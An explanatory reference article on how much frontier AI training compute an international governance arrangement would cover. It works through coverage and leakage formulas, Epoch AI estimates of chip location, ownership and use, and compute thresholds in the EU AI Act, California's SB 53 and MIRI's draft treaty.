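# Coverage of international arrangements over frontier AI training compute

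## What an international body for training compute would do, and what coverage means

An international body for training compute would be an organisation through which states set common rules for the computing power ("compute") that developers use to make the most capable AI systems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. No such body exists as of December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering that such rules would need, places the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". The US president told a summit in November that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). But more than 30 countries have backed a declaration that urges states to explore whether a new AI institution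 is needed (Regroup Playbook, *Look to the Skies*).

If states founded an international body for training compute, some would join and others would not, and both groups would have large stocks of chips. The body's rules would therefore apply to only part of the world's frontier training. Coverage refers to how large that part is and what remains outside it. It depends on how developers train models.

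### How developers train a frontier model

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training, the weights are close to random. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text or images, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with new batches until the data or the budget runs out. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the total number of those steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 (2019) and about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, to train GPT-4 (2023). A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its time.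 That scale has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

The speed at which chips do the work is a separate quantity, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a rule that limits one need not limit the other. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, that would have the same rated speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The conversion is rough, because memory and the links between chips also affect how fast a cluster can train. With it, though, one can go from hardware to work:

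training compute = chips (in H100e) × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × fraction of rated speed achieved × seconds of running

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100e with a facility of about 10 megawatts. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, some six times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A cluster ten times the size would do the same amount of computation in a little over five weeks. A fairly modest stock of chips can thus complete a large training run if it runs for long enough.

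Most developers want to finish quickly, so they concentrate the work in large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that training and running advanced models typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in such centres, with fast networking, cooling and a heavy power supply. Belfield adds that the most capable systems take months to train and occupy a large fraction of a company's compute throughout.

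Someone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or, more commonly, rent them from a cloud provider, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Renters use the chips by remote access, sending instructions over a network and receiving the results. A developer in one country can therefore train a model on chips that are in a second country and belong to a company from a third. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

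### Why compute, and what a body could do with it

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so two users cannot occupy the same chip at once, and whoever holds it can cut a user off by disconnecting the network. Officials can count chips and look up their specifications, and large clusters are hard to overlook because they draw so much power.

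The hardware also comes from only a few firms. Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Dutch firm ASML. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists much the same advantages and adds that frontier AI requires compute. But its brief cites Sastry and colleagues, who include Belfield, so the agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it appears.

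Although harm usually comes from use, there is a case for regulating training because it is still large in scale and done by few developers. Sastry and colleagues argue that no regulator could find every deployment, since a finished model runs on relatively few chips and copies can spread to many users through publication or theft. Some dangers could also arise on the developer's premises before any release.

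All this shows that rules on compute are feasible, but not that they would be sufficient. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less useful if larger runs stopped yielding better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread one run over many distant sites. Sastry and colleagues concede that small, specialised models may be dangerous too. Counting chips also does not show how many operations they performed. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK arrangements he examined all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check, although cloud providers' billing records already contain chip-hours, chip types and power draw.

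An international body could register compute, inspect it, cap it or license its use. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Seven of the eight include a register of where chips are, and five would have operators report what the chips are used for. Seven would also have inspectors visit data centres to check that the hardware and the work match what the operator declared.

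A body could cap the FLOP in a single run, the number of chips that factories produce (two proposals), or the speed and numerical precision of the chips themselves (two proposals). Five proposals restrict the links between chips, on the theory that a thousand chips with slow connections cannot work well as one machine. Four would license training runs, requiring an authority's approval before training starts, and two would license developers or users. Koopmanschap and Barten left out proposals that deal only with institutional design, so these tallies describe what people who think about enforcement favour, not what governments would accept.

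The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a modest version in which a developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider would verify the notification before granting access to a large block of chips. The scheme would cover only large runs at first and could later become a licensing system. Belfield's more ambitious International AI Agency would leave regulation to each state, then harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A companion agreement would deny advanced chips to states without a certified regime.

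Neither design gives the body its own means of enforcing rules. Member states can enforce a rule on a training run only if at least one of them has power over the data centre, the chips or the people involved, and otherwise compliance is voluntary.

### The share covered

Coverage is the share of frontier training compute that an arrangement's rules apply to and that its members can lawfully reach. The following formula is this reference's own way of ordering the matter, and readers should not look for it in the literature:

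share covered = Σ(w × s × j) ÷ Σw

The sums include all frontier training runs in a given period, such as a year. For each run, w is its compute in FLOP. The scope term, s, is 1 if the run falls within the activities, sizes and purposes that the rules apply to, and 0 if it does not. The term j is 1 if at least one member has a jurisdictional link to the run, and 0 if none does. A jurisdictional link is a fact that lets a member apply its law: the site, the owner of the chips, the developer, the market served or the origin of the chips. Because the terms multiply, a run counts only if it is both in scope and within some member's legal reach.

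Suppose four frontier runs take place worldwide in a year, and the rules apply to runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP. For simplicity, suppose also that members claim no authority over a run based on the market served or where the chips came from.

| Run | Compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Site | Owner of chips | Developer | s | j | Counts as covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Member | Member | Member | 1 | 1 | 5 |
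| B | 3 | Non-member | Member | Non-member | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | Non-member | Non-member | Non-member | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | Member | Member | Non-member | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The share covered is (5 + 3) ÷ 10, or 80 per cent.

Members reach run B only because a company from a member state owns the chips. If that company sold the data centre to a local firm, the share would drop to 50 per cent, even though no chips had moved. Run D takes place on a member's soil but falls below the threshold the members chose. Halving the threshold would cover it and raise the share to 85 per cent, whereas adding members or extending their laws further abroad would not help. A lower threshold would still leave out run C.

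Legal reach is also not the same as compliance. One can add a factor e to each run, for the chance that the developer obeys the rule or that a member manages to enforce it:

effective share = Σ(w × s × j × e) ÷ Σw

Suppose e is 0.9 for run A, which takes place entirely in its owner's home state, and 0.5 for run B, where the host state might forbid the owner from admitting inspectors. The effective share is (4.5 + 1.5) ÷ 10, or 60 per cent. Nobody could measure e with much confidence until an arrangement had operated for some years. It seems better to calculate the 80 per cent first, from facts about sites and owners, and to treat the discount as a judgement.

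### The largest run outside

Even with 80 per cent coverage, an actor outside the arrangement may be able to complete a large training run. Suppose the developer of run C has 30,000 H100e of its own. At 40 per cent of rated speed, these chips would complete the run's 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. In a year on a single run, they would reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three quarters of the size of run A. This figure is the largest run outside, meaning the biggest training run that an actor beyond the arrangement's reach could complete, whatever it has done so far. The measure means little without a time limit, which here is one year. Run D does not count because a member hosts it and can extend the rules to it at will.

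If run C were replaced by fifteen runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, each by an unconnected developer with 2,000 H100e, the compute outside the rules would be unchanged and the share covered would still be 80 per cent. But unless these developers pooled their chips, none of them could exceed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a twentieth of run A. The same share can therefore leave either a near-rival or only small, separate projects outside the rules.

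Which measure matters depends on the concern. The UN Scientific Advisory Board worries about an "AI arms race", in which each side hurries because it expects the other to. A developer that accepts delays and inspections loses less if most of its competitors' compute is under the same rules, and the share of compute covered is a reasonable first indication of that. The share is also the natural measure for anyone who cares about the total amount of frontier training under supervision. But it can mislead even about race pressure, because companies and governments watch their closest rival more than the average one. The developer of run C, with 15 per cent of the world's frontier compute, might keep the leaders hurrying on its own.

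If the worry is one dangerous project, such as a model that gives real help with a biological weapon or that its developer cannot control, the share covered matters little, because safe training by other developers would not reduce the harm. The more useful measure is the largest run outside the arrangement, compared with the compute that the dangerous capability requires. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this requirement may fall over time as methods improve. An arrangement that held every outsider to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore be protective in one year and useless some years later, even if the share covered and the largest outside run stayed the same.

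### Leakage

So far the runs have stayed put. In practice, rules give people a reason to move or to do more elsewhere, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get round hardware checks that depend on location. Leakage, a term from climate policy, is the rise in a regulated activity outside an arrangement that its rules cause, as a share of the cut inside:

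leakage = rise outside caused by the rules ÷ cut inside

If the members cap every run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, run A shrinks from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a cut of 2 × 10²⁶. Some of its customers and investors turn to the developer of run C, which rents more chips from a company in a non-member country and enlarges its run from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leakage is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25 per cent, and worldwide training compute falls by 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁶.

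Leakage includes only the growth outside the arrangement that the rules caused. If run C would have grown to 1.8 anyway, the rules caused a rise of only 0.2, and leakage is 10 per cent. To calculate leakage from the growth they see, observers must also estimate what would have happened without the rules.

Both leakage and an effective cap lower the share covered. With run A at 3 and no reaction from anyone, the share in the example falls from 80 per cent to 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent; the growth of run C lowers it further, to about 71. Even a duty to register can cause leakage. If a developer moves a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to a non-member state, on a non-member's chips, to avoid the paperwork, the cut inside equals the rise outside, so leakage is 100 per cent. If the developer, itself from a non-member state, moves the run to a foreign data centre that a member's company owns, the run is outside the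 members' territory but still within their legal reach, so no leakage has occurred.

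## Where AI compute is, who owns it and who trains on it

Calculating the share covered for real training runs would require a list of those runs, with the size, site, chip owner and developer of each. No developer or government publishes one. The closest substitutes are estimates of where the world's AI chips are, which companies own them and which developers use them. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that derives them from customs records, company accounts, press reports and satellite images.

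Epoch AI says it bases its ownership figures on its own estimates of chip sales, so an error in the sales estimates would carry over to the ownership figures and could not be detected from either dataset. The sales estimates cover five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which make up the large majority of capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, not the 16-bit speed used above. Most AI chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit, so the count hardly changes. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs (its in-house AI chips) equals about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66, based on the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

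### Location

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which presents a database of chip imports released in October 2026 and updated in November. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent is in other countries.

The database combines customs records with data on domestic production. This approach suits the industry because most of TSMC's chips come from Taiwan and must cross a border to reach their users. But the accuracy of customs records depends on what traders declare. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, whereas Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The 72 per cent figure is also based on cumulative deliveries, so it may include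 retired chips and new ones still waiting for a data centre. Import records also don't identify who used the servers after they arrived.

The US share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter describing the same data second-hand, reports that the US received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If those figures are right, and if developers do their largest runs on their newest chips, the US share of the hardware that matters most for frontier training is closer to 78 per cent than to 72. The newsletter also reports that China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. A register that counted chips without adjusting for speed would therefore make China's share look almost twice as large.

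Earlier estimates added up the performance of the large AI clusters that researchers could identify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the US had the majority of the total and China came second, and that companies, not governments or universities, owned most of the machines. In Epoch AI's cluster data for May 2025, the US had about three quarters and China 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch's data up to July 2025, warned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The change from 15 to 10 per cent is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the older figure is a share of the clusters that researchers had found and the newer one is a share of the chips that manufacturers had supplied.

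### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a newsletter Epoch AI published in May 2026, gives a world total of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so the five companies owned about 14 million. Google had around 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, which leaves about 7 million for the other three.

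Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The figure covers all Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips and, because it measures ownership, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

That leaves nearly a quarter of the world total with other owners. Some of it belongs to SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, and some to cloud companies such as CoreWeave, a US firm that specialises in AI. But Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Owners* that it has no complete breakdown, and it assigns a significant minority of the chips to "Other" customers. The dataset tracks quarterly purchases from 2022, with thinner coverage before 2023, and relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

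The greatest weakness of the 71 per cent figure is now probably its age. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, they added some 33 million more, and the stock from which the 71 per cent was calculated is now well under half of the total. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The five companies may well have kept or increased their share, but the latest figure is for the end of 2025.

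### Use

The developers with the most compute mostly do not own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five US developers had available at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
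| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world total depends on how quickly buyers put new chips to work. With a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38 per cent of them. With a two-quarter delay, 12 million were running, and the five had 51 per cent. The May newsletter, using earlier and more tentative figures, concluded that the five probably used less than half, and OpenAI alone 10 to 15 per cent. It suggests that the rest probably went to smaller developers, published models that anyone can run, and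 systems for images, biology and recommendations.

The OpenAI estimate is the firmest, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts a 90 per cent probability on this figure covering only the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads. It divides the power that OpenAI added each year among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales, calculates the number of chips from the wattage of a typical server for each model, and converts the result into H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud services in 2025 and the going hourly price of a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figure.

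The evidence on Anthropic's compute conflicts. The main source is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud services that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of its fleet. Epoch AI widened its interval for Anthropic to reflect this uncertainty. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier models, advertising systems and, at Google, cloud customers.

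It is also unclear whether to count chips that a cloud company uses to serve a developer's models to the cloud company's own customers. If a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI may have no power to move those chips to training. Counting them changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 per cent.

The table includes no Chinese developers. Epoch AI says that leading Chinese laboratories belong in such a dataset in principle, because they compete on model quality, but that it started with US companies because it knows them better. There are therefore estimates of China's share of compute by location and by owner, but no matching estimate of how much compute Chinese developers use.

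The use of compute may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The May newsletter offers what it calls a naive illustration: if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. This growth might well stop sooner, since investment in AI hardware is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But if even part of it happened, rules that applied to these two companies would cover a growing share of compute without any new members joining.

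### Why the figures disagree

The 72 per cent of compute located in the US and the 71 per cent owned by five US companies describe different sets of chips. The location figure includes chips on US soil that belong to other owners, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, and runs into 2026. The ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep in data centres abroad, and stops at the end of 2025.

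Suppose a Chinese developer rents chips from a US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia. The compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use, and each of the three states has a jurisdictional link to any training run on those chips. Each of the three datasets corresponds to a different link, so they measure different quantities.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provided roughly a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026. None of those chips are Chinese by location or ownership. At Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's total sales. Adding them to the 5 per cent that Chinese companies acquired openly would close most of the gap with China's 10 per cent share by location, if the customs data capture smuggled chips, which is uncertain.

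For US developers, the widest gap is between who owns the chips and who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, but at the end of 2025 they together had the use of about 2.9 million H100e, 18 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Google owned around a quarter of the world's compute, but its frontier laboratory used less than half of that.

Contracts can also quickly change who uses a data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the larger Colossus 2. The chips stayed in place under the same owner, but Anthropic now decides which models they train. An arrangement that relied on developers' membership would have to keep track of such deals, whereas one that relied on sites or owners would not be affected.

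### The coverage of five memberships

The table uses these figures to estimate what different groups of members would cover. It applies the formula for the share covered to chips instead of runs, counting each H100e once. The estimates assume that the rules apply to all AI compute and that members reach a chip only through the link in the second column.

| Members | Link | Share of AI compute covered | Share outside |
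|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Site | 72% | 28% |
| United States and China | Site | about 82% | about 18% |
| All states except China | Site | about 90% | about 10% |
| All states except the US and China | Site | about 18% | about 82% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Ownership | 71% | 29% |

An arrangement that included every country except the US would cover 28 per cent of AI compute by site. Adding China to an arrangement that already includes the US would raise coverage by 10 percentage points, and adding all the remaining states would raise it by another 18.

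China matters at least as much as the rest. Their 18 points are spread across many countries, and some of the chips there belong to US companies that a US-led arrangement might reach anyway. China's 10 points are in one state with its own developers and chip industry. If only China stayed out, the arrangement would still cover about 90 per cent of compute, but the largest training run outside it would probably be Chinese and could be very large.

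Ownership could raise the US figure considerably. If, for illustration, US companies owned half of the compute in third countries and the US applied its law to them there, its coverage would rise from 72 to 81 per cent without any other state joining. The host states' laws would still apply to the same chips, so the 18 per cent in the fourth row partly overlaps with what the US could claim, and the shares of two rival arrangements could add up to more than 100 per cent.

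Despite its 71 per cent coverage, the arrangement among companies would leave a gap, because it would include the five largest owners of chips rather than the leading developers. It would reach most of the chips that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use. But it would not include SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary trains mostly on its own hardware in Memphis. That subsidiary, then called xAI, produced Grok 4 in the largest training run on public record. A code of conduct for the five owners would probably not have applied to that run.

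### From chips to training runs

These are all shares of total AI compute, but coverage concerns frontier training, which is a small part of it. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Before it, companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial data and train models they never release.

In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still so in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of its compute, or under 440,000 H100e on average, which is less than 3 per cent of an operating world stock of 16 million. If the other four developers had the same pattern, final runs by all five would account for less than a tenth of that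 stock, so the location of the chips counted in the table would be weak evidence of where the large runs take place.

Training compute can be examined directly, but only for models whose size is known. The commentator Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, assigned it to the developers' countries, and split joint projects equally. The US and China accounted for nearly all of it in the current year. On this basis, an arrangement between those two states that reached their developers wherever they trained would cover almost all training compute, instead of 82 per cent, and an arrangement among all other states would cover almost none, instead of 18 per cent. But the database is a selection, and the calculation leaves out models without a numerical estimate, including many of the largest recent ones.

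Grok 4, released in July 2025, took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, but there may have been larger ones. According to the May newsletter, data are limited after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers do not release the weights or technical details, and the closed models of 2026 have no public estimate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If the trend held, the largest run by mid-2026 was around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This figure is extrapolated from Grok 4, and developers may instead have put more of their new chips into experiments or into serving users.

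Even these runs need only a small share of the world's chips. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 145,000 H100e would complete a run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days, and 40,000 would complete it in a year. Those 40,000 are 0.2 per cent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. Even if an arrangement covered 99 per cent of AI compute, an outsider with enough skill and patience could therefore match the largest known run. Matching the extrapolated run of mid-2026 within a year would take about 200,000 H100e, or 1 per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

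Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is outside any US-led arrangement. According to Epoch AI, it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. In May Epoch gave the target for Colossus 2 as around 1.4 million H100e. If SpaceX has reached that target, Horinger has roughly 100,000 H100e, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at the same 40 per cent efficiency. That is two and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4 and half of the extrapolated figure for mid-2026. The practical limit is probably lower, because Huawei's chips may achieve less than 40 per cent of their rated speed in a large run and a developer is unlikely to want to wait a year for one model.

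## What the rules count and what they leave out

Most laws and proposals set their scope (the term s in the formula for the share covered) with a compute threshold, the amount of training FLOP above which a duty or prohibition begins. Developers plan their chips and running time in advance, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

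Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide which models are general-purpose. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10²². It raised the figure because the models below 10²³ in its sample came from academic and non-profit researchers, whom it did not mean to regulate. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

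California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The same threshold appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

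The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, wants far lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code and data for review and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI was still promoting the draft in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026).

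The last column of the table gives the number of H100e that would reach each threshold in 100 days at 40 per cent of rated speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Consequence above it | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Prior approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10²³ | EU AI Act | Documentation and copyright policy | 29 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of older models | 29 |
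| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban on new training runs | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Published information, incident reports | 29,000 |

Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times California's threshold, 50 times the EU's and 500 times that of MIRI's proposed ban. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally have lower thresholds than laws, and the proposals they list begin regulation at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield estimates that even GPT-2, from 2019, exceeded the lowest of these. The laws mostly require paperwork and precautions from companies that already train large models, whereas several of the proposed treaties are meant to stop such models from existing.

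Coverage depends on what a system does as well as the FLOP used to train it. In the EU, a model counts as general-purpose only if it can also generate language, or images or video from text, so a system that forecasts the weather or plays chess does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP that the body oversees.

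### What goes into the total

Two developers can do the same work and report different totals if they must count different things. The European Commission starts the count at the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and adds all later training by the same developer, even after release. It also counts compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute used to generate all 100.

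The EU total leaves out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research that only informed the staff. It also leaves out compute used for auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers during training. Since experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, a large part of the compute behind a model may never enter its total. The rules also allow an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer could estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith, and so stay below the threshold, when it had used 1.2 × 10²⁵.

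SB 53 similarly adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original run. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights. It requires a developer to count either the operations it performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so the developer cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit precision. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching would not lower the total there either.

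The rules differ most when a company trains another company's model further. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally. As a result, a company modifying a model the size of Grok 4 could use nearly 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 17 times the systemic-risk threshold, before reaching the one-third limit.

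If the second company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, and that model is a systemic-risk model, the company's limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model of Grok 4's size, this is 50 times lower than the limit for a company that knows the original figure. The MIRI draft avoids this discrepancy by capping further training of any model that predates the treaty at 10²³ FLOP, which is 0.02 per cent of the original compute for a model like Grok 4.

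### The limit of 16 chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a FLOP threshold on chips they do not know about. The MIRI draft therefore requires any cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or the equivalent memory, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The 16-chip limit makes it slow to exceed the 10²⁴ threshold in secret. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 50 per cent use, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

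10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the time to two years. MIRI's November 2025 post *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a run of that length unprecedented and says inspectors might detect it.

The limit does much less to support the lower thresholds. At the same 8-bit speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Someone with an undeclared but legal cluster could therefore exceed the cap on retraining an older model in under eleven weeks. At these thresholds, the treaty would depend more on honesty, informers and intelligence services than on counting chips.

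One commenter on the draft said a limit of 16 chips seemed a bit too low, because 16 chips running at 16-bit precision would need nearly 2,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe. The commenter proposed a limit of about 64 chips, which would take some 50 years to match the largest known run even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. One of the draft's authors replied that the disagreement came largely from the gap between 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that 8-bit precision was the better assumption.

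The reply's arithmetic is correct. At 8-bit speed, 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so a limit of 64 would do little to protect the ban. The remaining dispute is over the ban's threshold. The commenter takes the harmlessness of existing models as evidence of what is safe. MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and concludes that the threshold should be well below the frontier. There is good reason to accept a chip limit of roughly the proposed size only if one accepts a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁶.

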